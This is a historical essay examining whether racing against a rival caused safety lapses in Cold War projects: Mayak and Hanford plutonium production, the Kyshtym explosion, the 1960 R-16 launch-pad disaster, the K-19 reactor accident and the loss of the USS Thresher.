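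Khariton's choice of the copied design is weak evidence that a trailing side will choose safety over speed, because that design was both quicker and more likely to work. A failed test would also have ruined the project's leaders, whereas the fuel recovery mostly harmed workers and prisoners. Kurchatov was an exception among the leaders, since he exposed himself to the radiation too. One of his film badges, now in the plant's museum, recorded 42 roentgens (roughly 0.4 Sv) in a single day.

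The copied bomb exploded on 29 August 1949 at the Semipalatinsk test site, in Kazakhstan.

### The Techa River

Mayak discharged liquid waste from the separation plant into the Techa, a small river that villagers used for drinking water, livestock and vegetable gardens. The discharges totaled about 100 petabecquerels, a unit for the number of radioactive atoms that decay each second. About 98% of this was released in 1950 and 1951, according to *Overview of Dose Assessment Developments and the Health of Riverside Residents Close to the "Mayak" PA Facilities* (2009). Researchers modeled the early discharges because they had no environmental measurements for the plant's first three years. Their estimates of the average dose over 25 years range from 0.074 to 1.4 sieverts.

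About 30,000 people living along the river were affected between 1949 and 1956. According to *Eurados review of retrospective dosimetry techniques for internal exposures to ionising radiation* (2020), people near the plant received much of their dose from contaminated mud and soil on the banks, while those far downstream received most of theirs from radioactive strontium in water and food. The body treats strontium much like calcium and stores it in bone.

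The Soviet authorities failed to take two precautions. Storing the waste would have protected everyone on the river. Even if the discharges had continued, telling people to stop using the water and giving them clean wells would have prevented much of the harm downstream. Medvedev writes that the authorities put secrecy first between 1948 and 1953, and the villagers went on using the river. Officials moved about 8,000 people from 21 settlements, but only in 1955.

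### Hanford in wartime and after

The United States had built its own plutonium plant during the war, at Hanford in Washington State. When the Americans began the Manhattan Project to build their first atomic bombs, they did not know whether they led or trailed Germany. But by the end of 1943, according to Medvedev, the American and British governments had heard that German work on uranium had nearly stopped. Hanford began production a year later.

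Hanford released nearly 685,000 curies (about 25 PBq) of radioactive iodine from tall chimneys in 1944–1947, according to the US government's Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments (ACHRE). In 1991 WISE, an anti-nuclear information service, reported an older, lower estimate that attributed about three-quarters of the total to 1945. Germany surrendered in May of that year, so fear of a German bomb cannot explain most of the haste with which the plant ran, though it may explain why Hanford existed. The war with Japan lasted until August, and by then the project no longer depended on the German threat to keep going.

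The amounts released show that a rich country also polluted its surroundings when it hurried. Although the Techa received four times as much radioactivity, these amounts alone cannot establish which plant harmed its neighbours more, because the isotopes and the routes of exposure differed. Iodine-131 loses half its radioactivity every eight days, whereas strontium-90 takes about 29 years. Hanford's iodine spread through the air over a wide area, while villagers along the Techa drank from the contaminated river.

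Cooling times give a more direct comparison of haste. Diakov reports that Mayak began processing its first fuel after only 30 to 40 days in the cooling pool, when 3 to 7% of the original iodine-131 remained. At Hanford, 90 to 100 days had become common by 1949, which leaves less than 0.05%. But by then Hanford had been running for more than four years and the United States had a stock of bombs, while Mayak was just starting.

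*Correction of confidence intervals in excess relative risk models using Monte Carlo dosimetry systems* (2017) describes workers' average gamma doses at Mayak as substantially larger than those at Hanford, and attributes Mayak's doses to poor knowledge of radioactive materials. American workers did similar work with smaller doses, so plutonium could be made without such high exposure. The comparison cannot isolate the effect of being behind in the race, because the two plants also differed in money, equipment, experience and the rights of their workers.

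American managers kept secrets too. During the war, General Leslie Groves, head of the Manhattan Project, refused to allow a practice evacuation at Hanford because it might reveal the project. In 1946 a Hanford biologist posed as an agriculture official to measure iodine in farm animals without telling their owners. According to The Washington Post, Senator John Glenn said that the weapons programme had exposed large numbers of workers to possible danger and done nothing to warn them.

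Hanford became more careful after the war. An advisory panel told the new Atomic Energy Commission that wartime levels of risk were no longer appropriate. The plant let fuel cool for longer and, from 1948, used scrubbers and filters to remove iodine from its exhaust gases. By 1949 daily iodine emissions had fallen to about a thousandth of their wartime peak. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs at the time, so the change fits the theory that a competitor with a comfortable lead can take more care. Peace and better knowledge would also have encouraged the plant to take more care.

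### The Green Run

After detecting the Soviet test, the US Air Force wanted to know how much plutonium the Soviet Union was making. One idea was to look for the gases that a separation plant gives off. Emissions from the American plant at Hanford were by then so low that aircraft could not detect them more than two miles away, so the Air Force, the Atomic Energy Commission and the plant's contractor deliberately arranged a larger release.

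On 3 December 1949 Hanford's staff dissolved fuel that had cooled for just 16 days, with the scrubbers switched off. About 8,000 curies of iodine-131 escaped, roughly 1% of the amount Hanford released in 1944–1947. The experiment became known as the Green Run because barely cooled fuel was called "green". The weather was not as planned, but Jack Healy of the plant's radiation-safety division decided to go ahead. The gases lingered near the plant for several days. Contamination on vegetation reached 400 times the level then thought safe for livestock over the long term, and animal thyroid samples also exceeded the limit many times over.

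ACHRE concluded that the effects on public health were quite limited. This was partly luck, because nobody yet knew that people, especially children, would take in most of their iodine through milk. Herbert Parker, Hanford's manager, judged the danger negligible but said his safety staff would resist doing it again.

The Green Run is a clear case of a leading side taking more risk because of a rival's progress. It is poor evidence for a race to the bottom, because American officials did not know how Mayak treated its workers or its river. They were responding to a successful Soviet test, and they relaxed Hanford's precautions for a single experiment. The experiment may not have been useful, since the Air Force's secret histories of atomic intelligence do not mention it. The larger American response to the Soviet test was to develop the hydrogen bomb.

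### How far the race was to blame

The push to catch up with the United States is the best explanation for the fuel recovery. Kurchatov knew that the work was dangerous, and there was a safer way to unload the fuel. The main objection to the safer method was that it would lose fuel and time. There is no evidence in the record that managers without a rival would have ordered the same work.

The deadline for the first bomb explains much less of the damage to the river. Nearly all the discharges came after the first Soviet test in August 1949, and workers' doses were still very high in 1951. The race continued after the test because the Soviet Union now wanted an arsenal. Diakov describes constant demands from above for more plutonium. Kurchatov proposed running the first reactor well above its design power, at 170 to 190 megawatts in winter, and Mayak started three larger plutonium production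 reactors between April 1950 and September 1952. Pressure from the rivalry may therefore have contributed to the discharges even after the deadline for the first bomb had passed.

Hanford's history also suggests that the river discharges were avoidable, even in a hurry. Its managers stored much of their liquid waste from the beginning, at the height of a war. Mayak's leaders could have spent more money and time building storage. The historian Kate Brown blames a small budget as well as the rush to end the American monopoly, and writes that plant leaders saved money on training, facilities and radiation monitoring. Such cost-cutting can happen without a foreign competitor, but competition with the United States gave Soviet leaders a reason to start production before the plant was ready.

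Secrecy was probably the main reason villagers kept using the Techa for so long. The race gave the Soviet government a reason to hide the plant, but the government hid far more than national security required. Officials could have closed the river without revealing how much plutonium they made. Brown adds that security officers kept workers ignorant of the materials they handled, so those who might have protected themselves did not know they should.

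Prison labour made it easier to order dangerous work and to ignore its effects. Prisoners could not refuse, and nobody recorded their doses. Released prisoners often went to remote labour settlements instead of home, where they might have talked about the work. But free workers and senior scientists also received large doses, so prison labour cannot have been the main reason for the high radiation levels. Using prisoners increased the number of people harmed and left historians without a count of them.

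Neither country fully understood the effects of radiation, particularly the cancers that appear many years later and the ways fallout enters food. This ignorance helps explain Hanford's early iodine releases and some of the exposure at Mayak. It does little to excuse the January 1949 decision, which Soviet leaders made knowing that workers would receive harmful doses, or the failure to move villagers away from the Techa after people had begun to fall ill.

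No one can say exactly how much each cause contributed, partly because they reinforced one another. On the available evidence, haste was the main cause of the exposure during the fuel recovery, while secrecy and underinvestment did more than haste to prolong the harm along the river.

### The explosion of 1957

Conditions gradually improved after the first bomb. Plant managers introduced rules to protect workers' health in 1949 and respirators in 1952. The newer reactors had a leak detector on every channel, so operators could replace a damaged tube without shutting down the reactor. Uranium was also far more plentiful, so saving every cylinder mattered less.

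Mayak's staff stored the most radioactive waste in tanks, which was much safer than putting it in the river as long as the tanks worked. Such waste produces its own heat and needs constant cooling. In one tank the cooling failed, the liquid dried out, and the nitrate and acetate salts left over from the separation process became explosive. The tank blew up on 29 September 1957, in what is now called the Kyshtym disaster.

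*Electron paramagnetic resonance measurements of absorbed dose in teeth from citizens of Ozyorsk* (2014) gives the total release as 740 PBq. *Dose estimates and their uncertainties for use in epidemiological studies of radiation-exposed populations* (2023) gives the airborne part as 74 PBq. The two figures fit the usual account that about nine-tenths of the waste fell close to the tank and the rest drifted across the surrounding countryside.

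A working cooling system, or a reliable warning that it had stopped, would have prevented the explosion. The lack of both is hard to blame on the race for the first bomb, which had ended eight years earlier. By 1957 the Soviet Union had tested a two-stage hydrogen bomb, and managers had already had years to inspect and repair the tanks. The continuing arms race may have kept their attention on output, and habits from the rushed early years may have survived. But showing that the race caused this accident would require evidence that someone put off repairs to make more plutonium.

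## The R-16 missile explosion of 1960

On 24 October 1960, a Soviet intercontinental missile, the R-16, exploded on its launch pad at the Tyuratam test range (now the Baikonur Cosmodrome) in Kazakhstan. The explosion killed around a hundred people, including Marshal Mitrofan Nedelin, who commanded the Strategic Missile Forces and was in charge of the test. The accident is often called the Nedelin disaster.

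The R-7 was the first intercontinental missile to fly, but it was a poor weapon. The Soviet Union wanted the R-16 so that it could deploy missiles in large numbers and keep them ready to fire. According to The Space Review's *Unleashing hell*, the R-16 could carry a five- to six-megaton warhead about 11,000 km. The United States was already deploying its Atlas missiles, so the Soviet Union was behind in usable weapons.

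Soviet leaders knew this but told the world the opposite. Days before the planned launch, Nikita Khrushchev boasted at the United Nations that his country was making strategic rockets "like sausages from a machine". Siddiqi notes that this was plainly untrue of intercontinental missiles. Many Americans nevertheless believed in a "missile gap" that favoured the Soviet Union.

The R-16's chief designer, Mikhail Yangel, also faced competition at home. His design bureau was competing to supply the next generation of Soviet weapons with Korolev's, which was working on another new missile, the R-9.

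### Why the crew could not simply empty the missile

The R-7 burned kerosene with liquid oxygen, which boils away at ordinary temperatures, so crews could fuel it only shortly before launch. The R-16 burned unsymmetrical dimethylhydrazine (UDMH) with an oxidiser called red fuming nitric acid, and both stay liquid without refrigeration. They ignite on contact, so the engine needs no igniter, but a leak or a valve that opens at the wrong moment can start a fire.

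The acid also ate away at the seals in pumps and valves, and an R-16 could stay fuelled for only a few days. The designers put membranes across the pipes below the tanks to keep the liquids away from the engines until launch. Small explosive charges burst the membranes when the crew was ready. Once the membranes had burst, the missile could stay fuelled on the pad for no more than two days according to RussianSpaceWeb's *Nedelin's disaster*, or 24 hours according to an account from the Kyiv Polytechnic Institute.

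The launch team had no procedure for draining the tanks. Even if it had improvised one, the missile would have had to go back to the factory for new seals before another launch attempt. According to the Kyiv account, a second missile would have taken at least a month to prepare.

### 21 to 24 October

The missile had given trouble since testing began at the range on 26 September. On 3 October the State Commission, which Nedelin chaired, set the launch for 23 October. Engineers were still struggling with the new flight control system on 20 October, but they declared the tests complete that evening. The next morning they moved the missile to the pad.

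The launch team fuelled the R-16 on 23 October 1960. The safety rules required all nonessential staff to leave before fuelling, but about 150 people stayed, including Nedelin and Yangel. Technicians then found a leak of about 145 drops a minute. The managers judged it acceptable and told a chemical unit to keep it under control.

Later that day the crew sent a command to burst the membranes on the second stage's oxidiser line. Faulty wiring in the control panel caused the command to burst the membranes on the first stage's fuel line instead, which started the two-day limit. Within minutes, explosive charges on the valves of a first-stage engine went off without a command. A device that distributed electrical power around the missile then failed.

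Major General Konstantin Gerchik, the range commander, later said that his team proposed draining the missile and taking it off the pad, but their superiors refused. By some accounts, Nedelin shouted that a nuclear war would leave no time for such things. At about 6 p.m., the crew stopped the launch preparations and began to replace the damaged parts while the tanks were still full.

Preparations resumed on the morning of 24 October. The State Commission gathered to watch from a wooden terrace 800 metres from the pad. When the crew announced another half-hour delay, Nedelin had himself driven to the missile to find out what was wrong, and many of his subordinates followed. Witnesses recalled that he took at least two calls from the Kremlin that day asking when the R-16 would fly. Gerchik had a chair brought for him, and Nedelin sat down 15 to 20 metres from the missile.

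The crew was now running tests and launch preparations at the same time. A sequencer switched on the missile's systems in a fixed order, and after a series of tests somebody had left it in its post-launch position. By the time the men in the command bunker noticed, the batteries on both stages were live and the crew had burst the second stage's membranes, so only a single valve kept the fuel and acid out of that stage's engine.

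The men in the bunker decided to turn the sequencer back to zero. On the way, it passed through a setting meant as a backup for starting the second stage in flight, which opened the valve. At 18:45, half an hour before the planned launch, the second-stage engine fired. Its flame burned through the first stage's fuel tank directly below, and the missile exploded.

RussianSpaceWeb estimates that 250 people were near the missile, while Siddiqi estimates about 200. The fireball was up to 120 metres across. Some of those who ran were caught at the fence around the pad or in melted tar. Yangel survived because he had gone for a cigarette with two electrical specialists, who reportedly hoped to talk him into another delay.

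### How many people died

An official list of 28 October 1960, which stayed secret until the 1990s, records 74 dead and 49 injured. RussianSpaceWeb adds 16 of the injured who died later and two soldiers whose bodies were found outside the pad, for a total of 92. Boris Chertok, one of Korolev's deputies, put the toll at 126 in his memoirs. Siddiqi uses that figure but notes estimates ranging from 92 to 165. In 2024 Russia's emergencies ministry gave the official toll as 78, including only four deaths in hospital.

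The American space writer James Oberg visited the mass grave in early 1990 and counted 54 names. His guide thought the authorities had sent about 40 more bodies home, for a total of nearly 100 (Oberg 1990, *Disaster at the Cosmodrome*). A death toll between 90 and 99 has the best support, but the records are not fully consistent. RussianSpaceWeb reports that 84 soldiers and officers lie in the mass grave, although its own total includes only 74 military dead.

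### Which precautions would have helped

Clearing the pad would have saved most of the victims, though it would not have prevented the fire. Nobody needed the marshal or his followers beside the missile. The terrace where they had been standing was far outside the fireball, and soldiers from that observation post were the first to reach the survivors. Some technicians would probably still have died, because the repairs and final checks required people at the pad.

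Marshal Nedelin's presence also drew people to the pad who had no part in the test. Lieutenant Colonel Yevgeny Ostashev, who ran the testing of Korolev's R-7, died in the explosion after going there to get Nedelin's signature on paperwork for a different launch site.

The government commission that investigated the fire concluded that it would not have started if the crew had reset the sequencer before switching on the batteries. Siddiqi adds that the control system lacked a circuit to block stray commands to the second stage. With such a circuit, the crew could have made the same mistake without starting the engine.

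Draining the missile on 23 October would have prevented this explosion, though draining was also dangerous without a tested procedure. It would have left in place the control system flaw that all the earlier tests had missed. The next missile might have had the same accident unless engineers used the extra month to examine the electrical system properly.

### Who set the date?

Yangel and Nedelin hoped to present Khrushchev with a successful launch for the anniversary of the Bolshevik Revolution on 7 November. Chertok's memoirs suggest that no official plan forced them to hurry to launch by then. According to Smithsonian magazine's *The Nedelin Disaster* (2010), he wrote that the first launch was due in July 1961 and that the project was running ahead of schedule when Nedelin brought the date forward for the anniversary.

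This claim calls for some caution because Chertok worked for the rival design bureau and was writing decades later, but the missile's later history is consistent with it. The R-16 first flew on 2 February 1961, five months before the date Chertok gives, even though the programme had lost its first missile, a launch pad and many of its specialists. If Chertok was right, Nedelin could have written off the first missile, waited a month or more for another and still beaten the official schedule, missing only the anniversary.

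Early evidence also suggests that the anniversary mattered. In October, the Washington Post (1965) published an account from Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel who had spied for the West until his arrest. He, too, said that the authorities had rushed the test for the anniversary, and he could not have taken this from the memoirs, which came out later. But he also wrongly reported that the missile was nuclear-powered and that 300 people died, so he may have been passing on rumours.

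Competition with the United States explains why the Soviet Union wanted the R-16 quickly. NOVA's *Mishaps of the Space Age* emphasises the pressure to show that the country had working intercontinental missiles, and Khrushchev's boast at the United Nations must have added to it. But the R-16 did not enter service until November 1961, and delaying its first test by a few weeks would have made little difference to the balance of forces. The American threat therefore cannot explain why the missile had to fly before 7 November rather than in December.

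By the evening of 23 October the crew also had a technical deadline. The membranes had burst, so the managers had to launch within two days or lose the missile, and they would have faced that choice even without the holiday. The choice resembles the decision to save the fuel at Mayak in 1949, except that waiting for a replacement R-16 would have had little military effect.

### What the investigators blamed

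The next morning, Khrushchev sent Leonid Brezhnev to Tyuratam with a commission of inquiry. The commission found that the direct cause was a design flaw in the control system, which had allowed the engine valve to open during preparations. It also criticised the test's managers for being too confident in the missile and for making decisions without proper analysis.

Some later accounts give a different technical cause. The Soviet magazine *Ogonyok*, which published the first detailed story in 1989, suggested that a technician had plugged a cable into the wrong socket, and NOVA attributes the explosion to a bad wiring connection. The commission's explanation is more convincing because its members had access to the wreckage and the surviving witnesses.

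However, they were not independent. They included Dmitry Ustinov, who oversaw all Soviet weapons development, and Konstantin Rudnev, whose own deputy had helped to run the test. These men had good reason to blame a circuit and an overconfident launch team rather than a holiday deadline or telephone calls from the Kremlin. Boris Konoplev, who had designed the control system, died in the fire and could not defend his work.

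The flaw and the hurry may be connected. *The Nedelin Catastrophe*, an account posted on a rocketry forum, says that feuds within the Soviet rocket industry kept Yangel from hiring the country's leading guidance designer, and that Konoplev's system had received little testing before engineers installed it. The source is weak, but its account fits the trouble engineers had with the system until 20 October. More bench testing might have exposed the missing circuit.

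The commission's finding of overconfidence also makes the explosion harder to compare with formal models of a race. In the model of Stafford and colleagues, a laggard knows the danger and accepts it for a chance of winning. Nedelin does not seem to have thought the risk was serious, since he sat beside the missile. When someone suggested that he leave, he reportedly asked what there was to be afraid of. His case looks more like poor judgement under pressure than a calculated gamble.

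### Why nobody could order the marshal to leave

Gerchik and Lieutenant Colonel Grigoryants, the head of the directorate that tested the R-16, were the two men at the range responsible for clearing people from the pad. Both served under Nedelin, and Gerchik was also one of his deputies on the State Commission. To enforce the rules, either man would have had to order his own commander to leave and then keep working for him.

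The marshal had therefore chosen the deadline, chaired the body that approved the launch and commanded the officers responsible for safety, and nobody at Tyuratam had the authority to stop him. Once he had broken the rule himself, the rule was hard to apply to anyone else, and his staff could not easily watch from the terrace while he sat next to the missile. Grigoryants died in the explosion, and Gerchik, who was checking the leak, suffered severe burns.

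*The Russian R-16 Nedelin Disaster* (Abiin, Maricle-Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2015) proposes that the main contributing factor was a systemic flaw in safety management that grew out of cultural and political values. The events on the pad fit this view well. A marshal could also have overruled his safety officers in a programme with no foreign rival. The race gave Nedelin a reason to hurry, but the chain of command better explains why so many people were standing around a fuelled missile.

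### Secrecy and the return to testing

Brezhnev told the staff at Tyuratam that the commission would not punish anyone, because the guilty had already been punished. On 26 October Soviet newspapers announced that Nedelin had died in an air crash, and officials advised the families of the other victims to tell the same story. Secrecy even hindered the treatment of the injured. Officials at first refused to tell the local hospital which chemical had poisoned its patients, and disclosed it only after the doctors had asked several times.

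The commission recommended more tests of the control system, a review of the order of launch preparations and better safety measures. It also advised repairing the pad within 10 to 15 days and resuming tests in November, which left little time for these changes. The programme actually took three months to return to flight. The disaster also delayed preparations for the first crewed spaceflight, because several of the same organisations worked on both projects and Nedelin had chaired both State Commissions.

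The R-16 still became the first practical Soviet intercontinental missile, with 202 deployed by 1965. According to Oberg, the historian Curtis Peebles suggested that Khrushchev would not have needed to put missiles in Cuba in 1962 if the R-16 had succeeded sooner. That is speculative, since a delay of a few months was only one of many reasons the Soviet missile force was small.

It is harder to tell how much launch practice improved. On 24 October 1963, exactly three years after the R-16 explosion, a fire involving an R-9 missile caused further deaths at Baikonur, and the range has launched nothing on that date since. In March 1980, a rocket exploded during fuelling at Plesetsk, in northern Russia, and killed 48 people.

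The United States had little chance to react to the accident because it knew very little about it. An American reconnaissance satellite photographed Tyuratam a few weeks later, and an Italian news agency reported in December 1960 that Nedelin had died in a rocket explosion. The CIA had linked the explosion to the R-16 by October 1965 at the latest. Outside the government, Oberg still suggested in 1981 that a rocket bound for Mars had blown up. The *Ogonyok* article of April 1989 was the first account in the official Soviet media, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Reveal Details of ’60 Launch-Pad Disaster*.

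## Nuclear submarines: K-19 and the USS Thresher

A diesel submarine has to come up for air to run its engines and recharge its batteries. A nuclear reactor needs no air, so a nuclear submarine can stay underwater for as long as its food lasts. The US Navy put the first one, the *Nautilus*, to sea in 1955, and the Soviet Union followed in 1958. In November 1960 the *George Washington* left on the first patrol by a nuclear-powered missile submarine, carrying 16 Polaris missiles that it could fire while submerged.

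K-19 was the first Soviet nuclear submarine to carry ballistic missiles. Development of its class began in August 1956, according to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), so the project did not start as a reply to the American patrols. But once those patrols began, K-19 looked late and weak. It had only three missiles and had to surface to fire them. Their range was about 560 km, according to *The Widowmaker*, a short history in the US National Security Agency (NSA)'s Cryptologic Almanac. The Soviet Union was clearly behind, and its leaders wanted to catch up.

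### Why a reactor needs cooling after it stops

K-19 and the *Thresher* both had pressurised-water reactors. In these reactors, pumps circulate water between the hot uranium core and a steam generator in a closed loop called the primary circuit. High pressure keeps this water from boiling. In the steam generator, it heats a separate supply of water, which turns to steam and drives the turbines.

If a pipe in the primary circuit bursts, the pressure drops and the water boils. This stops the chain reaction, because the reactor needs liquid water to slow its neutrons, and the control rods then keep it shut down. But the fission products in the fuel keep decaying and giving off heat. Ølgaard (1996), in *Accidents in Nuclear Ships*, puts this heat at 6–7% of the reactor's previous power just after shutdown and about 0.5% a day later. For one of K-19's 70-megawatt reactors that had been running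 at full power, that would be more than 4 megawatts at first and 350 kilowatts the next day, still enough to boil away about half a tonne of water an hour. If nobody replaces the water, its level falls below the top of the fuel, which can then melt and release radioactive material.

### K-19

Workers laid K-19's keel at Severodvinsk, on the White Sea, in October 1958, and the navy commissioned the boat two years later. Popular histories describe a series of accidents in between that killed ten workers and a sailor. In January 1960 a mistake during a change of watch bent a control rod, and engineers had to take the reactor apart. On a test dive, water entered the reactor compartment because workers had left out a gasket. Some naval officers reportedly thought the early nuclear boats unfit for service but kept quiet for fear of punishment.

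A better-documented warning came in February 1961, when one of the reactors lost pressure. The NSA history calls the loss unexplained, though American analysts may simply never have learned the reason. Four months later the navy sent K-19 to a large exercise in the North Atlantic.

On 4 July 1961 a cooling pipe in one of K-19's reactors burst where nobody could reach it. The control rods stopped the chain reaction, but the core kept getting hotter and the crew had no ready way to cool it. Bellona (2003), a Norwegian environmental group, reports that the boat had no built-in emergency supply of coolant. According to other accounts, the designers included a backup system but the shipyard did not install it. If the shipyard left it out to save time, this is a clear case of a trailing side cutting a safety margin. If the designers never included one, inexperience or lack of space could explain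 the omission just as well as haste.

Captain Nikolai Zateyev ordered his engineers to improvise a cooling system. They cut off an air vent valve and welded a water pipe in its place, which lowered the temperature. They worked in an intensely radioactive compartment. Eight men died within three weeks, with recorded doses of 7.5 to 54 sieverts. A dose of 4 to 5 sieverts over a short time kills about half of those exposed.

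The NSA history gives a radiation level of about 5 roentgens an hour. The level where the men were welding must have been higher, because at that rate even the smallest of the fatal doses would have taken about six days to build up. The history also reports eight dead and about two dozen injured. Some accounts add 14 or 15 men who died over the next two years, but those deaths are harder to link to the accident. Soviet doctors recorded the survivors' radiation sickness as a nervous disorder to keep the accident secret.

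The cause of the leak is also uncertain. The official explanation was that a drop of molten metal had fallen on an unprotected pipe during construction and started a crack. A retired Soviet admiral, Nikolai Mormul, blamed a test ashore in which the builders, who had not fitted a pressure gauge, put the pipes under twice the permitted pressure. Both explanations trace the leak to a mistake by the shipyard, but neither proves that haste caused the mistake.

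The 2002 film *K-19: The Widowmaker* has confused the record further. It shows K-19 firing a missile from the Arctic ice, a scene the NSA historian found to be fictional. It also suggests the reactor might have exploded in a way that looked like a nuclear attack. Reactor fuel cannot explode like a bomb, and losing the water would have stopped the chain reaction. The danger was a meltdown that could have killed the rest of the crew. According to the crew's recollections, Zateyev threw most of the boat's small arms overboard because he feared a mutiny.

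A backup cooling system would probably have spared the men who made the repair, though it would not have prevented the leak. The accident had no visible effect on American safety. Some accounts say that American warships heard K-19's distress call and offered help, while the NSA history says that the accident went undetected at the time. Both could be true if the Americans never found out what was wrong.

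### Soviet and American reactor accidents

K-19 was not an isolated case. Ølgaard collected 61 reported accidents and incidents on nuclear ships, leaving out collisions and groundings. After he discarded the reports he did not believe, 35 Soviet or Russian events, five American events and one French event remained.

Fleet size alone cannot explain this difference, because the Soviet fleet was never close to seven times as large as the American one. Most Soviet nuclear submarines had two reactors and most American ones had one, but even counting by reactor, the Soviet fleet would have had to be three and a half times as large to explain the difference.

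Secrecy is a bigger problem, because navies may play down accidents while campaigners exaggerate them, as Ølgaard warns. His list may be missing American events as well as Soviet ones. The most serious accidents are harder to hide because a navy has to dispose of a ruined reactor. He found that the reported Soviet accidents closely matched what was known about damaged and dumped Soviet reactors.

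*Inventory and Source Term Evaluation of Russian Nuclear Power Plants* (Reistad and Ølgaard, 2006) counts six Russian cooling accidents that damaged the fuel. Ølgaard knew of no loss-of-coolant accident on any Western nuclear ship. Johnston's Archive's *Database of radiological incidents and related events* lists nine deaths and 83 injuries from one of the Soviet accidents, on the submarine K-27 in 1968. Reistad and Ølgaard also list five criticality accidents, in which a chain reaction ran out of control. All five happened during refuelling, repairs or tests, and two happened in the 1980s. By then the Soviet Union had the larger nuclear submarine fleet, so the early race to catch up cannot explain the whole record.

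The American navy owed much of its better record to Hyman Rickover, the engineer who ran its reactor programme for more than three decades. *Rickover and the Nuclear Navy* (Duncan 1990) describes how Rickover and his staff questioned a submarine's engineers before they could start its reactor for the first time. He went on almost every first sea trial. In 1961 he stopped all reactor work at the Portsmouth Naval Shipyard in Maine because its X-rays of welds were too poor to show whether the welds were sound. Duncan's book is an official history and is sympathetic to Rickover, but the absence of any known loss-of-coolant accident in the navy's programme supports its favourable view. Being ahead was not enough to make American reactors safe. In January 1961 a criticality accident killed three servicemen at a small reactor in Idaho that belonged to the US Army's separate programme.

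American officials considered rushing a nuclear ship to beat the Soviet Union. In 1959 the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission heard that the Soviets were having trouble finishing the nuclear icebreaker *Lenin*. If the navy sent its cruiser *Long Beach* to sea less complete, it might have the first nuclear-powered surface ship. Rickover thought an extra $1–2 million could get the reactor ready in time. In July the chairman and the head of the navy dropped the idea.

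### How the Thresher lost its margins

The *Thresher* was the most advanced American attack submarine, a type that hunts other submarines and ships. Its test depth, the deepest it was meant to operate, was about 1,300 feet (400 metres). This was nearly twice the limit for earlier American designs, according to an analysis of the accident records published by the U.S. Naval Institute.

The navy planned to build several more submarines of this class, and to use some of its features in Polaris boats, before the first had proved itself at sea. In January 1959 Captain Eugene Wilkinson, who had commanded the *Nautilus*, argued that the navy should build more of an older class while it learned from the *Thresher*. Other officers replied that the new features were not especially risky. In April 1960 Admiral Arleigh Burke, the chief of naval operations, gave the boat the highest priority in submarine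 construction because the Polaris programme needed its technology.

The Thresher's priority did not guarantee it the best workers. By August 1960 the Portsmouth shipyard had moved its best pipefitters and welders to a Polaris submarine. Yurso (2017), who served at the yard, recalls in *Unraveling the Thresher's Story* that missile boats usually won the competition for people and materials.

The main worry was the pipes that carried sea water, which submarines take in to cool their machinery. At the *Thresher*'s test depth, the water pushes on every joint with about 40 times atmospheric pressure. Many of the joints were silver-brazed, meaning a worker had melted a silver alloy into the gap between two pipes. Welding melts the pipes themselves together and makes a stronger joint. X-rays can also show whether a weld is sound, but they miss some faults in brazed joints.

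The navy had plenty of warning that brazed joints could fail. In November 1960 one gave way on the submarine *Barbel* near its test depth, and the boat took on about 18 tons of water in the three minutes it needed to reach the surface. Two more failed on the *Thresher* itself during a test dive in May 1961. After another leak that August, on the *Snook*, Rickover ordered welded joints for all reactor-compartment piping exposed to sea pressure. He had no such authority over the rest of the boat, where the Bureau of Ships, which oversaw submarine construction, was slower to act. Both organisations faced the same Soviet threat, so the difference must have come from the organisations themselves and their standards.

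In June 1962 the navy set off explosive charges near the *Thresher* to test how well it withstood shock, and 28 brazed joints failed. The boat returned to Portsmouth for an overhaul that was planned to take six months and 35,000 man-days but took nine months and more than 100,000 man-days.

By then, engineers had developed an ultrasonic test that could find bad brazed joints without cutting them open. In August the bureau told the yard to test as many as it could. By the end of November the yard had tested 145 of the older joints and found that 20 of them (13.8%) fell below the minimum standard. On 4 December it stopped testing older joints and did not tell the bureau about the decision or the results.

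The Naval Institute's analysis puts the number of such joints at more than 3,000. If the untested joints were as bad as the tested ones, the *Thresher* went to sea with about 400 substandard joints. That is a rough guide, because the tested joints were not a random sample and a poor joint does not always fail. Many officers trusted the joints because the boat had been to test depth more than 40 times, but it had not gone that deep since the explosions.

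The crew needed more time as well. The captain, Lieutenant Commander John Harvey, and his second-in-command had joined the boat in January 1963. Harvey stopped a dockside rehearsal in March after counting 456 defects, 186 of which he wanted fixed before he would sail. He had the authority to delay the boat and used it, which annoyed the yard. During the second rehearsal, the crew took 20 minutes to isolate a simulated leak. The *Thresher* left Portsmouth on 9 April.

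### The loss and the inquiry

The next morning, in water 8,400 feet deep, the *Thresher* started down towards its test depth. At about 9:13 the crew of the escort ship *Skylark* heard over an underwater telephone that the submarine was "experiencing minor difficulties" and was trying to blow its ballast tanks. Five minutes later they heard the sounds of a hull breaking up. All 129 people aboard the *Thresher* died.

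A naval court of inquiry heard 121 witnesses. It concluded that a joint in the Thresher's engine room had probably leaked, that the water had short-circuited electrical equipment, and that the reactor had then shut down. Without propulsion the submarine could not drive itself upwards, so it depended on compressed air to force water out of its ballast tanks.

That system also failed, probably because of ice. The air in the *Thresher*'s tanks was damp, and air cools as it expands through a narrow opening. When the court had the system tested on a sister boat, the *Tinosa*, at the pier, ice blocked the strainers in the air lines within about 30 seconds. According to the Naval Institute's analysis, the navy had previously tested such systems only for a few seconds at shallow depth. Yurso says the bureau had told the yard to remove the strainers and the yard put the job off, whereas the Naval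 Institute's analysis found that the crew had checked that they were in place, because dirt often damaged the valves.

The reactor's operating rules may also have deprived the crew of a chance to escape. After an automatic shutdown, valves closed and cut off steam to the engines. A restart under these rules took seven to ten minutes, according to Yurso, while the *Thresher* broke up about seven minutes after its machinery slowed or stopped. Decay heat, which had threatened K-19, could have made enough steam for a few minutes of propulsion. Rickover testified that his office had written an emergency procedure for using this heat but did not approve it for general use until after the loss. He denied that his rules had trapped the crew, saying that trained operators would break any rule to save the ship.

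The reactor may not have shut down. Yurso says underwater microphones recorded the shutdown, but Duncan reports that the specialists who had analysed the recordings later warned against relying too heavily on them. Duncan also doubts that anyone would describe a serious leak and a reactor shutdown as minor difficulties. The message and the test on the *Tinosa* provide stronger evidence for the failure to blow the tanks.

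More ultrasonic testing would have helped only if a brazed joint did fail. A dependable ballast blow system would have helped regardless of how the accident began, though it might not have overcome serious flooding at that depth.

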